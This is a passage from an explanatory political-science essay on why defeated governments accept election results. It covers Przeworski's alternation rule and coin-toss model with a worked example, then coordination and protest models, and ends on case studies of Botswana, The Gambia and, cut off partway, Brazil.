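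Contestation is hard to observe where one party always wins. The party may be popular and willing to leave if it lost, or it may hold elections only because it wins them and would cancel the first one it lost. The election record is the same in both cases. The classifiers therefore used what later writers call the alternation rule. They count a regime as democratic only once an incumbent has lost under the existing rules and left, and as a dictatorship until then. When a long-ruling party eventually loses and leaves, they reclassify its earlier years under the same rules as democratic.

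The rule can misclassify successful young democracies. Voters tend to keep governments that deliver growth, so such a democracy may go decades without an alternation, and the data will record its years of growth under dictatorship. Knutsen and Wig (2015), in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type*, argue that this makes democracy look worse for the economy than it is. They test this by recoding multiparty regimes without an alternation as democracies, as Przeworski and his colleagues had advised, and by comparing the original coding with one that uses only what was known at the time. The same bias could distort estimates of how democracy affects civil wars and coups, but Knutsen and Wig found fewer signs of it there.

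Botswana was the standard hard case. Przeworski recalls that only a handful of country-years were hard to classify under the 1996 scheme, and that most of them came from Botswana. The Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) won twelve elections in a row, starting in 1965, the year before independence from Britain. Botswana therefore counted as a dictatorship under the alternation rule, even though it held regular multiparty elections and, thanks largely to diamonds, had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world.

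The BDP lost the thirteenth election, in October 2024, and left office. TRT World reported that President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had announced the final results, when his party was fourth in the parliamentary count, and promised a smooth transition to the opposition's Duma Boko. Demand for diamonds had slumped and unemployment had passed 27%. As in the pattern Knutsen and Wig describe, growth had kept a popular government in office, and it lost power when growth failed.

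Applied today, the rule would reclassify nearly six decades of Botswana's history from dictatorship to democracy, although nothing about those decades has changed. The new label is probably right, but the 2024 election is weak evidence for it, because a party that finishes fourth has very little means of staying in power. Masisi's departure shows that the BDP left after a rout in 2024, but not whether it would have left after a narrow loss in 1974, when it had different leaders and the state was much younger.

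Wahman, in *The Resilience of Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, challenges the rule from the opposite direction. Competitive authoritarian regimes hold multiparty elections that the government tilts heavily in its favour. An opposition that wins inherits the tilted system, and Wahman argues that it often has good reason to keep it. Such an alternation shows that one government could lose, but the next may be harder to remove.

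### First alternations since 2008

The count of 68 countries is now well out of date. At least four countries that had never changed ruling parties through an election by 2008 have since done so: Nigeria in 2015, Malaysia in 2018, Seychelles in 2020 and Botswana in 2024. Botswana's is the clearest case of a first change since the start of 2024. New states also affect the total, so subtracting four from 68 would not bring it up to date. South Sudan, for example, became independent in 2011 and had still not held a national election by Botswana's 2024 election.

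On Przeworski's figures, countries with a single alternation are far from safe, since about one spell in six broke down before the second. Nigeria had its first alternation in 2015, and the winners were still governing in 2026. After Malaysia's first, in 2018, the winning coalition fell apart within two years, and the party it had beaten soon returned to government without winning an election. Seychelles had its first in 2020 and its second in 2025, when the party that had lost in 2020 won back the presidency.

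## Why would a party that could stay in power obey the result?

The electoral record shows how often defeated governments leave office but doesn't explain why they do. Przeworski had proposed an explanation in the first chapter of *Democracy and the Market* (1991), long before he compiled that record. He wrote that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections". A 2023 explainer on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, calls this arguably one of the most important ideas the discipline has produced.

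A party that loses an election faces years under somebody else's decisions, and it may be a government that still commands the army. Przeworski argues that a party accepts defeat when it expects to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting over this one, so his explanation does not rely on honour or love of democracy. According to student notes on the chapter, archived at Wikisum, he describes democratisation as "institutionalizing uncertainty". Everyone knows the rules and knows that another election is coming, but nobody knows who will win it, so the loser has a reason to wait. Political scientists call such an arrangement self-enforcing, because each side keeps to it for its own benefit and no outside power has to impose it.

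### Government by coin toss

Przeworski gave the simplest version of the argument in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). The minimalist conception comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. This definition leaves out equality, justice and everything else that people hope democracy will bring. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Przeworski defended it on the grounds that elections let citizens get rid of governments without bloodshed.

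To find out what makes this possible, he left out even the voters and supposed that a coin, not necessarily a fair one, decides who governs. The incumbents stay on heads and leave on tails. The winners take office, take as much as the constitution allows, and must toss the same coin again when their term ends. The losers stay out of office and accept what is left. Incumbents can't improve their chances by governing well, so if the parties still keep the peace, the reason cannot be that elections make governments represent the people.

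Przeworski describes this world with two numbers, *x* and *e*. The winner gets a share *x* of whatever there is to divide, which is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. The incumbent wins the next toss with probability *e*. Each party compares what democracy is worth to it, counting this term and all later ones, with what it could expect from a violent conflict. These values are D_W and R_W for the current winner, and D_L and R_L for the current loser. Democracy survives if D_W is greater than R_W and D_L is greater than R_L.

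The first condition keeps the winner tossing the coin, and the second keeps the loser from rebelling. Each condition depends on the other, since a loser who expects the winner to cancel the next toss has no reason to wait for it. An incumbent party that has just lost has only the loser's prospects, but until it leaves office it still has most of the winner's means of fighting.

### A worked example

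The numbers that follow are illustrative. So are the rate at which parties discount the future and the formula for the value of refusing, because Przeworski's essay gives neither.

Suppose that one term of government is worth 1 in total, and that both parties value each term at 0.8 of the one before it. All terms together are then worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5. The loser gets 1 − *x* now. At the next election it loses again with probability *e* and wins with probability 1 − *e*. The winner's position works the same way:

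D_L = (1 − x) + 0.8 × [e × D_L + (1 − e) × D_W]

D_W = x + 0.8 × [e × D_W + (1 − e) × D_L]

Adding the two equations gives D_W + D_L = 5. Subtracting the first from the second gives the difference between them:

D_W − D_L = (2x − 1) / [1 − 0.8 × (2e − 1)]

This difference measures the stakes, or how much worse off a party is out of office than in it. The loser's position is worth (5 − stakes) / 2.

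If the winner gets 70% and has a 60% chance of re-election, the stakes are 0.4 / 0.84, or about 0.48. The loser's position is then worth about 2.26 and the winner's about 2.74.

Suppose that the loser can refuse and fight. If it prevails, it keeps everything for good, which is worth 5. It prevails with probability *p*, and fighting lowers its payoff by *C* whether or not it prevails, so refusing is worth 5*p* − *C*. With even odds and *C* = 0.5, refusing is worth 2.0. The loser complies because complying is worth 2.26. It would refuse if *p* were above about 0.55, because 5*p* − 0.5 would then exceed 2.26.

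If the winner takes 90% and has a 90% chance of re-election, the stakes rise to 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.22. The value of the loser's position falls to about 1.39, so the loser refuses to accept the result. It would now fight if its chance of success were above about 0.38.

Changing one number at a time separates the two ways in which a winner can make defeat intolerable:

| Value of the loser's position (refusing is worth 2.0) | 60% chance that the incumbent is re-elected | 90% chance that the incumbent is re-elected |
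|---|---|---|
| Winner takes 70% | 2.26: complies | 1.94: refuses |
| Winner takes 90% | 2.02: just complies | 1.39: refuses |

In this example, a loser can put up with a greedy winner more easily than with an entrenched one. When the incumbent has a 60% chance of re-election, the loser waits an average of two and a half elections for its next win, compared with ten when the chance is 90%.

The same arithmetic limits what a prudent winner will take. With these odds and this much damage from rebellion, the loser complies as long as the stakes stay below 1. A winner with a 60% chance of re-election can take up to 92% without provoking a fight, but one with a 90% chance can take only 68%. Przeworski argues more generally that incumbents who are free to set both *x* and *e* may still hold back, provided that a rebellion would do enough harm to both sides. If rebellion becomes more harmful to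 the loser alone, the loser puts up with more.

The example also shows that the rules can do little to make a very strong loser give up power. Since the winner gets at least half, the loser's position can never be worth more than 2.5, however fair the coin. If the harm from fighting is 0.5, a party with more than a 60% chance of winning a fight will therefore refuse to leave under any rules. A beaten incumbent with a loyal army might have a 90% chance. If the winner takes 70% and has a 60% chance of re-election, that incumbent would leave only if the harm from fighting exceeded about 2.24, over four times the amount assumed above. Moderate winners can't impose that much harm, but citizens and officials sometimes can by refusing to cooperate with a usurper.

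The illustration makes force look too attractive by assuming that the victor keeps everything for good. In the lecture slides *Democracy*, Przeworski (2024) counts 555 elections and 320 coups that changed who held power after the Second World War. Some of those coups removed people who had themselves taken power by force. A party that expected to be overthrown in the same way would value a victory by force at less than 5, and would be more willing to accept defeat at the polls.

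### Why not divide power by strength?

Przeworski himself raises the objection that if fear of a fight keeps the parties moderate, they have no obvious reason to hold elections. In the example, two parties that fight can expect 5 between them minus the cost to each, or 4 in all, while two that keep the peace share the full 5. Both parties would therefore always prefer some peaceful division to fighting. Evenly matched parties could each take half permanently and avoid the bad years in opposition.

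He argues that nobody could write the contract, because it would have to say what happens in every future situation. Somebody must therefore decide whatever it leaves open, a power he calls "residual control". A ruler who holds it permanently can use each unforeseen decision to weaken the other side, which makes it easier to do the same with the next one. The ruler might sincerely promise not to do this, but the other side would have no reason to believe it. So the parties settle what they can in a constitution, namely the limits on incumbents and their chances at the next election, and let residual control change hands.

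The conditions that Bayard thought Jefferson had accepted in 1801 are a good example of an incomplete contract, because nobody could have included the Louisiana Purchase among them. Jefferson bought the territory two years later, roughly doubling the size of the country, and most Federalists opposed the purchase.

Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, also explain elections by the need for credible promises. They ask why elites respect elections in countries where ordinary voters are weak and lack a free press or civil liberties. In their formal model, competitive elections let members of the elite credibly promise to share power with one another, so the elite has a reason to respect the vote even if voters could not enforce it.

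Przeworski's argument about contracts explains why parties take turns in power, but they could do that without elections, by governing alternate terms or tossing a coin. He accepts this and asks what difference voting makes.

### What a vote count reveals about a fight

His answer is that voting is a way of "flexing muscles". If everyone is about equally strong, or equally well armed, the larger side in an election would probably also win a war, and both sides can see this without fighting. Losers learn that they would probably be beaten if they rebelled, and winners learn how many people would resist if they cancelled the next election or took too much. Dictators lack this information, so they need secret police to find out who opposes them.

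The idea is much older than game theory. Przeworski cites the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that societies adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, because authority had to be placed where the force was. James Bryce, a British historian and politician, assumed in 1921 that citizens' physical force roughly matched their voting power.

If we assume, very roughly, that a party's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the vote, the loser of a two-party contest always has less than an even chance. Under the milder rules in the worked example, a loser needs a 55% chance before it fights, so every loser would leave. If the winner takes 90% and has a 90% chance of re-election, a party with 45% of the vote would fight. On this reasoning, narrow defeats are more dangerous than heavy ones, mainly when the winners are greedy or hard to remove.

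Przeworski adds a caveat that seriously weakens this part of his argument. Once waging war becomes "professionalized and technical", he writes, votes no longer show who would win. They were a better guide in 1801, when the federal army was small and Pennsylvania's governor was counting on his militia. In a modern state, a party with 40% of the vote and a loyal army would usually beat the other 60%. The army is most likely to side with the party in office, so the argument is weakest when the loser is the incumbent.

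He replies that votes still contain information about people's passions, values and interests, and show who would rebel and over what. This is true, but an incumbent learns more from them about what it would lose by staying than about its chance of succeeding. A government that has just lost 60 to 40 can tell from the count that a majority of the country might strike, withhold taxes or fill the streets, but not whether its troops would obey.

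Twenty years later Przeworski repeated both the argument and the caveat almost word for word in *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of his book *Crises of Democracy* (2019). He also repeated the earlier essay's remark that in a democracy "people who have guns obey those without them", and again called this a miracle. He doesn't explain in either version why armed professionals obey.

### Why some losers still refuse

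In the 2019 chapter, losers weigh their chance of prevailing by force (*p* in the worked example), the cost of fighting (*C*), the loss they suffer by being governed against their will (*x*), and their chance of winning next time (*e*). Przeworski says the calculation can go either way.

He also says that elections keep the peace only if something, but not too much, is at stake. Only the upper limit follows from the model, since a loser with nothing at stake would have no reason to fight. The lower limit is about voters, who may stop taking part if they repeatedly change the government and their lives stay the same.

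Some conflicts have no division that both sides can accept. Przeworski's example is Chile under Salvador Allende, the socialist president whom the army overthrew in 1973. Allende's coalition insisted on nationalising a group of large firms all at once, while the opposition would accept only one firm at a time. The coin-toss model assumes that the parties can divide what is at stake in any proportion, so it explains little about such conflicts.

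The chapter also addresses an objection from other rational choice theorists. If a party intends to reject a defeat, its opponents should foresee this and refuse to take part, because winning would not bring them power. Parties that agree to hold an election should therefore also obey the result. Przeworski replies that they sometimes don't, citing Honduras in 1932 and Costa Rica in 1948, where losers rejected the result and democracy fell. (The chapter gives the Costa Rican date as 1958, apparently a misprint.) He attributes such cases to uncertainty. A party may enter an election expecting to gain something and then lose more than it can bear, and its opponents may have thought it would tolerate defeat.

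An incumbent may hold a fair election and then refuse to accept defeat, even in the mildest version of the worked example. Suppose it has a 58% chance of winning a fight, and using force is worth 2.4 to it. It has a 60% chance of winning the election, which is worth 2.74, and a 40% chance of losing, which is worth 2.26 if it leaves office. Holding the election is therefore worth about 2.55, more than using force, so it holds one. If it loses, leaving is worth less than using force, so it refuses. An opposition that knew all this would expect the refusal, but one that put the incumbent's chance of winning a fight at 50% would be surprised. An incumbent's willingness to hold a fair election is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the result.

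Refusals can also spread. According to Good Authority, if Republican leaders try to reverse a defeat, Democratic leaders may conclude that they would never win again once those Republicans were back in power. In the model's terms, the Democrats now see a lower chance of returning to office, although no election rule has changed. They then have less reason to give up office when they lose, and the Republicans can see that too.

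In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) offers what he calls second thoughts on the 2019 book. He is now less alarmed by the rise of far-right parties, which he does not consider a threat to democracy as long as voters can still remove them. He writes that defeats are always temporary while democracy lasts, and that it lasts when winners do not abuse their power and losers are willing to wait. He worries most about a government that delivers what a majority wants while dismantling voters' means of removing it. Its supporters must then choose between policies they like now and the power to dismiss the government later, and some will choose the policies.

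The worked example suggests why an opposition may let this go on for too long. If the winner takes 70%, the incumbent's chance of re-election can climb from 60% to almost 88% before an evenly matched loser prefers to fight. By then the opposition is waiting eight elections on average for a win, and the government may have put its own people in charge of the police and the army. That would also reduce the opposition's chance of winning a fight, so it might never reach the point of refusing the result. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with Gultasli, Przeworski said that people may tolerate small transgressions but that major violations eventually meet resistance, which is less reassuring if the transgressions can stay small until resistance is hopeless.

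### Does the record fit the theory?

Przeworski supports the theory with evidence on which democracies survive. By his 1999 estimates, a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for prices) could expect to last about eight years, and one between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. Parliamentary democracies could expect to last 72 years and presidential ones 21. He thinks presidential systems are fragile because voters seldom remove presidents. Of the presidents who could run again and did, two-thirds won, and most presidents left because of term limits.

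This evidence fits the idea that losers comply only if they have a realistic chance of returning to power, though most of it has other explanations. A party with two-thirds of the seats can often rewrite the constitution on its own, and it may owe its size to a crisis that was already endangering democracy. Like the breakdown rates for electoral spells, these figures are only indirect evidence of whether losers comply.

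Przeworski has explained the effect of wealth on compliance in two ways, which use "at stake" in different senses. His 2024 slides say that less is at stake in a rich country, meaning the difference between being in office and out of it. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, so the same difference in policy hurts the losers less. Maravall and Przeworski's *Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2003) says that parties in rich countries obey because they have more at stake, meaning what they would lose if they tried to set up a dictatorship and failed. In the worked example, the first would bring *x* closer to a half and the second would raise *C*. Both changes favour compliance, and both explanations may be true.

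### Duty, legitimacy and restraint

Many people would give a simpler answer: losers leave because they believe they ought to. *Why Do Political Parties Obey Results of Elections?* (Maravall and Przeworski, 2003) describes three versions of this view. People may value the rule of law whatever results it produces, feel bound by the outcome of rules they agreed to, or have a law-abiding temperament formed by their culture. Both this view and the self-interest theory predict that losers will often comply, so an ordinary departure does not show which explanation is right.

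In 1999 Przeworski made two replies to the claim that people who vote acquire a duty to respect the outcome. He agreed with the legal theorist Hans Kelsen that majority rule does not follow from the premise that nobody counts for more than anybody else. He also said he knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply. The first reply is about whether the duty exists, but people can feel bound by a duty that philosophers cannot derive. The second is fair, but he also had no direct evidence that parties make the calculation he describes.

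In the introduction to *Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Maravall and Przeworski call the idea that law rules because people feel obliged to obey it "a figment of the imagination of jurists". They say it mistakes a description for an explanation, because people can behave regularly without following any rule. Brazilian governments, for instance, consult São Paulo's confederation of industry about tax bills, although no law tells them to. The example shows that power can produce regular behaviour without duty, but not that duty is missing when a government leaves office.

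Przeworski (2024), in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, calls cultural explanations "highly unlikely" and says that self-interest is enough to explain compliance. But an explanation that is enough to account for compliance may not be the true one, or the only one. Bayard, for example, had both cultural and self-interested reasons for giving way in 1801.

Telling the theories apart requires cases in which duty and interest conflict. John Jay's refusal to recall New York's legislature in 1800 looks like one, since it may have lost his party the presidency and nobody is known to have threatened him with force. A defender of the self-interest theory could reply that Jay feared for his reputation or expected the Republicans to retaliate. A similar reply can be made about any peaceful departure, because nobody measures a loser's chance of winning a fight or how much harm the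 loser would suffer by trying. Observers can estimate in advance how much the winner takes and how likely the loser is to return to power, so the theory is easier to test on those. If refusals to leave were no more common where the winner took a lot and the loser was unlikely to return, that would count against the theory.

Other people's sense of duty could also lead an incumbent to leave, even if he feels none himself. A president who cares only about power still needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders. If they believe that a beaten president has no right to give orders, he is unlikely to keep power and his best course is to leave. He then acts purely out of self-interest, but the explanation depends on other people's belief in legitimacy. Maravall and Przeworski come close to this when they point out that a party can force its way into office after losing a vote, but it still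 will not have won the election. Everyone will see it as a usurper. They rightly treat this as a fact about incentives, but the incentive exists only because people accept the rule about what counts as winning.

Novillo (2025), in *Instituciones democráticas y violencia política*, accepts most of Przeworski's account but argues that it leaves out self-restraint. He says elections alone do not keep the peace, because political violence also occurs in countries that hold competitive elections and respect the results. His main case is Argentina, where protesters attacked Congress in 2017 and a gunman later tried to kill Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, a former president. He proposes an informal norm that the opposition should let the government lead instead of obstructing it at every opportunity, an idea he takes from Schumpeter, and that the government should stay open to the opposition's influence,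 which he takes from Kelsen. He also cites Juan Linz's warning about parties that follow the rules themselves but excuse violence by others.

Argentina supports Novillo's claim about violence, but it doesn't show that losers need self-restraint to leave office. He says that governments with strong authoritarian tendencies lost elections there, put the country through turbulent transitions, and left. Przeworski can also explain much restraint without any norm, since winners who fear a rebellion have reason to hold back. In the 2019 chapter he cites the political scientist Sebastián Saiegh, who found that riots in democracies were more frequent where legislatures passed very few of the government's bills or nearly all of them. Novillo would expect this pattern, because a blocked government and a shut-out opposition are the two failures he describes. Przeworski explains it differently, arguing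 that people take to the streets when they can get nothing through parliament. The two accounts would differ over a party that could obstruct or exclude its opponents without risk. Novillo thinks democracy needs such a party to hold back anyway, but he does not say what would make it do so.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that agreements based on self-interest last only while the parties' interests happen to coincide, and that a party that grew stronger would abandon them. Przeworski's model partly answers this worry, because the parties expect office to change hands and allow for that when they decide that democracy is worth keeping. But they do not allow for a change in who would win a fight. In the worked example, a loser whose chance of winning a fight rises from 50% to 60% switches from complying to refusing, even though the constitution and the vote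 are unchanged. If such a party knew how strong it was and left office anyway, that would be good evidence that it acted from duty.

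## Who can make an incumbent leave after a refusal?

A loser's chance of winning a fight depends on whether soldiers, police officers and officials obey the loser's orders, although the coin-toss model treats that chance as fixed. Each of them decides partly by guessing what the rest will do. An officer who disobeys alone will probably go to prison, but if most officers disobey, they are fairly safe, and anyone who kept obeying may end up on trial. Protesters also have to guess how many others will join them, since the police can arrest a hundred people much more easily than a hundred thousand.

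Game theorists call this a coordination problem. It has two stable outcomes, one in which nearly everyone resists and one in which nobody does, because in either case a person who switched alone would be worse off. A whole country can therefore obey an incumbent whom almost everyone wants gone.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing officials as a coordination problem among citizens with different interests. In the model, as Fearon (2006) restates it in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a ruler can violate the rights of one or both of two groups. Resistance requires sacrifice, and it works only if both groups take part. The ruler's obvious strategy is to rob one group and leave the other alone, or even share the proceeds with it.

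Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler takes 3 from the farmers each term and gives 1 to the townspeople, and that resisting costs each group 1. If the townspeople considered only this term, they would keep the money. But suppose they expect that if they abandon the farmers now, the farmers will never help them, and the ruler will take 3 from each group every term after this one. If they value each term at 0.8 of the one before, abandoning the farmers gains them 1 now but loses them 12 later, so they do much better to spend 1 helping the farmers.

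For this to work, the groups must agree in advance on which acts they will both resist, which is difficult because the same act hurts one and benefits the other. A constitution or a pact between party leaders can specify these acts. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that law in general depends on such agreement, because ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard for what is punishable. They argue that the standard has to be clear, stable, open and universal. "The loser leaves on 20 January" meets all four requirements well, but "the government must not abuse its power" is not clear, which is a large part of why backsliding is harder to resist than a cancelled election.

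The model also assumes that the favoured group could be the next victim. If the townspeople expect to remain the ruler's favourites, they gain 1 every term by staying out and have no selfish reason to resist. Supporters of a governing party are often in this position, or believe they are.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik looked for this behaviour among American voters in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked a national sample to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party and policies. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges. On average, candidates who held such a position lost about 12% of their vote share. In the match-ups that most resembled real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and held typical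 party views, the loss was about 3.5%. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over such a position if they had to vote for the other party instead. Respondents also punished the other party's candidates more severely than their own for the same conduct.

Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) reports experiments in the United States and 22 democracies worldwide, in which people tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served policies they liked. This is a bigger problem for Weingast's model than ordinary selfishness, because the two sides then disagree about whether a violation has happened. Svolik and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments in seven European countries and found the most tolerance for violations on the illiberal right. But when Derek Holliday and colleagues (2024) directly asked some 45,000 Americans whether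 they supported violations of democratic norms, large majorities of both parties said no. People may sincerely oppose violations and still vote for a violator because they care more about taxes or abortion.

None of these experiments tested whether people would obey a president who had lost an election and stayed in office. The candidates in Graham and Svolik's experiment mostly bent rules whose importance a voter could easily play down, while refusing to leave office is much more blatant. The results are therefore better evidence about backsliding before an election than about refusal after one.

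### What the electoral calendar adds

Fearon raises the objection that if the threat of rebellion can make a ruler obey elections, citizens could skip the elections and use that threat to demand good government directly. Przeworski had tried to answer another version of it.

In his model, a ruler has a fixed sum to distribute each term and keeps whatever she does not hand out. Each citizen then decides whether to protest, at some cost, and the ruler falls if enough of them do. If everybody can see everything the ruler does, elections are unnecessary. Patient citizens (again valuing each term at 0.8 of the last) can hold her to 20% of the total, because 20% of every term forever is worth as much to her as seizing everything once and then losing office. They protest even when she cheats only one of them, because each believes that if they let it pass, nobody will protect anybody in future and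 the ruler will take everything.

Fearon concedes that this is hard to believe of a large population, where nobody would notice one person staying at home. He suggests it is more plausible if the "citizens" are organised groups that can already act together, such as trade unions or branches of government, or if protesting becomes safer as the crowd grows. The model also has less attractive solutions, in which a small group able to depose the ruler lives well and everyone else gets nothing. Fearon compares these to dictatorships that depend on the army and the large landowners.

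Elections become useful when each citizen can see only their own share. Someone the ruler has cheated can protest, but the rest of the country will not notice a protest by one or two people. Fearon shows that if a protest must reach some minimum size above one before others can see it, the ruler can keep everything without facing any protest. She can cheat people separately because they have no way to tell each other.

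A fixed electoral calendar solves this because everyone knows the date. If the ruler cancels the vote, everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it too. If she holds the vote, the published count combines citizens' private complaints into a total that everyone can see. In the model, citizens then do as well as they would if they could watch everything the ruler did.

Elections also save citizens from unnecessary rebellions. Suppose one term in ten goes badly even under an honest ruler and citizens can't tell bad luck from theft. Without elections they have to rebel after every bad term, because a ruler who could blame bad luck would always steal. With elections they can vote her out and need to rebel only if she refuses to go. If she expects them to rebel, she leaves, and they don't have to.

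The 2006 draft makes the loser's decision too easy, though, because she will certainly fall if she stays and gets nothing either way, so she may as well leave. In the published version, Fearon (2011) considers a ruling faction that controls the army, might prefer to fight, and may not believe a promise of compensation for leaving. Compliance is possible again if today's losers may win later, which is Przeworski's chance of return. But voters then have less control, presumably because a party that expects to return has less to fear from being voted out.

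The calendar helps only when the violation is obvious. Fearon calls subtle fraud, such as adding votes in a few districts, the potential "Achilles' Heel" of the arrangement, so he thinks election observers can matter a great deal if they say clearly whether a vote was fraudulent. In one study he cites, Armenia's president did almost 6% worse in the first round in 2003 at polling stations that observers visited, and the visits were close to random. That is good evidence that observers discourage cheating, but it doesn't show that their reports help citizens act together. Ukraine in 2004 is a better example of reports having that effect, since monitors' reports prompted the protests that overturned a rigged presidential vote.

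Fearon also points to 1989–92, when the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 transitions, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Incomes and civic culture do not change that fast, so he suspects that people copied the successful crowds they saw abroad. But many dictators also lost their foreign patrons when the Cold War ended, which would have weakened them even without this copying. Fearon does not claim that his models explain the wave.

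### The result as a measure of popularity

Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, model the election result as only an imprecise public measure of the incumbent's popularity, with no legal force. Each citizen knows how he feels about the incumbent and uses the result to guess how everyone else feels. The incumbent can leave at once, or stay, see how many people protest, and then decide again.

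Suppose that staying in office is worth 1 to an incumbent if nobody protests, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of potential protesters who turn out, reaching 0 if they all do. Leaving is worth 0.6, minus a fifth of the harm that the protest would do her if she stayed. With these invented figures, she gives up once half of the potential protesters are in the streets. If somebody offers her a comfortable exile that raises the value of leaving from 0.6 to 0.8, she gives up once a quarter are.

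Suppose 30% of people dislike the incumbent so much that they will protest whatever happens, another 30% never will, and the remaining 40% will join only if they expect the protest to succeed. If the election result makes these proportions clear to everyone, the 40% can all join, in which case she leaves, or all stay at home, in which case she stays. Election law can determine which happens, because people in the middle expect each other to follow its rule. They protest if she tries to stay after winning 49% of the vote but not after winning 51%, even though her popularity is almost the same in both cases. An incumbent who expects this protest leaves before it starts.

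When the result is a poor measure of popularity, the people in the middle know too little about one another to choose between two outcomes in this way. An incumbent may still leave after a bad enough result, but how bad it must be depends on factors such as the danger of protesting, and would match the legal threshold only by chance. She also has more reason to wait and see how many people protest. Little and colleagues contrast George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Nicolas Sarkozy in France in 2012, who conceded promptly, with Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia in 2003 and Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000, who claimed victory and left only after crowds came out.

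The 50% rule works only if the count is informative and enough people are open to persuasion. In an earlier draft, Little and colleagues add that citizens must not be too polarised. If 45% always protested and 55% never did, no law defining the winner would change how many people protested.

### Doubt about the count

Duley and Gai (2024), in *Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests*, add doubt about the election itself. In the earlier model, a voter who detests the incumbent and reads that she came close to winning concludes that his own views are unusual. In Duley and Gai's model, he may instead conclude that something went wrong with the election, in which case he learns little from the result about how many people agree with him. He can't predict the size of a protest, so he is less willing to join one. Because others reason the same way, the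 threat of protest shrinks and the incumbent becomes more willing to refuse to concede.

This finding depends on the assumption of fat tails, which means that very large errors in an election result are much more likely than under the usual bell curve. With fat tails, the more the result clashes with a voter's feelings, the more he blames the process, whereas under a bell curve he would still put a good deal of trust in the result.

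Doubt about an election result does not have to be justified to help an incumbent. The University of Auckland's *Why do some politicians cling to power after electoral defeat?*, a summary of the paper, lists gerrymandering, social media campaigns, foreign interference and lawsuits among the possible sources of doubt. An incumbent who expects to lose therefore has good reason to attack the voting system before the election. She can succeed by leaving enough people unsure what their neighbours think, even if she does not convince a majority that the count is false.

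This seems to conflict with the many cases in which fraud brought people into the streets. In an extension of Little and colleagues' model, public reports of widespread fraud lead to larger protests. The two papers are compatible if a definite finding of fraud helps an incumbent's opponents, while general suspicion helps an incumbent who means to stay.

Duley and Gai offer their model to explain why electoral rules in advanced democracies have turned out weaker than the standard theory predicts. They partly have the United States in 2020 in mind, but mass protest was not what made that refusal fail. Models of crowds may be about the wrong people. Little and colleagues mention in a footnote that their "citizens" could equally be members of the elite with the power to remove a leader. A few such people mattered most in the next two cases.

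### The Gambia, 2016–17

Yahya Jammeh seized power in The Gambia in 1994 and then won four elections. On 1 December 2016 he lost the fifth to Adama Barrow, the candidate of an opposition coalition. He conceded on television the next day and called Barrow to congratulate him.

On 5 December the electoral commission corrected an arithmetic mistake, which cut Barrow's lead from almost nine percentage points to under four. On 7 December the *Guardian* published an interview in which Fatoumata Jallow-Tambajang, a senior figure in the coalition, said that the new government would prosecute Jammeh within a year. On 9 December Jammeh went back on television, rejected the result and demanded a new election. The correction gave him a pretext, and the interview made leaving look much more dangerous, though only he knew how much either influenced him.

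The army chief, Ousman Badjie, had promised Barrow his support after Jammeh conceded, but now sided with Jammeh. On 13 December soldiers occupied the electoral commission's offices. That same day four West African presidents arrived to talk Jammeh into leaving. One of them, John Mahama of Ghana, had conceded his own defeat on the day Jammeh withdrew his concession. They failed to persuade him, and their regional organisation, ECOWAS, began to threaten force.

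Gambia's bar association and teachers' union called on Jammeh to go, as did several of his ambassadors. He asked the Supreme Court to annul the election, but the court had too few judges to hear the case. The head of the electoral commission fled in early January. The information minister resigned about a week later, and several other ministers followed as the end of Jammeh's term approached.

On 17 January Jammeh declared a state of emergency, and parliament extended his term by three months. His vice president resigned on 18 January. Badjie told reporters the same day that he would not make his soldiers fight the foreign troops on the border over a political dispute. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and the UN Security Council backed ECOWAS's recognition of him. Senegalese-led troops crossed the border that day, then halted for a last round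 of talks. Badjie recognised Barrow as commander-in-chief on 20 January. The presidents of Guinea and Mauritania negotiated Jammeh's departure, and he flew into exile on the night of 21 January.

Jammeh's first concession probably made his refusal harder to sustain. Gambians had heard him say that he had lost, so they didn't have to wonder whether others believed the count. But no crowd removed him, and tens of thousands of people fled the country. The ministers who resigned did so after ECOWAS had threatened to invade, so their departure is weak evidence that Gambians could have removed him without outside help. The foreign troops solved the officers' coordination problem, because each officer could see that resistance was hopeless and could be fairly sure that his colleagues saw it too.

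Few countries could repeat this. The Gambia has a very small army, and Senegal surrounds it except on the coast, which leaves it open to a kind of threat that nobody could make against Brazil.

### Brazil, 2022–23

Jair Bolsonaro lost the Brazilian presidency to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on 30 October 2022, by 49.1% to 50.9%. He had told his supporters for years that they could not trust the electronic voting machines. Brazil's electoral court, which runs elections, announced the result that evening. Arthur Lira, the president of the lower house and an ally of Bolsonaro, accepted it the same night. Bolsonaro said nothing for almost two days. He then spoke for about two minutes without conceding, and his chief of staff said the transition would begin.

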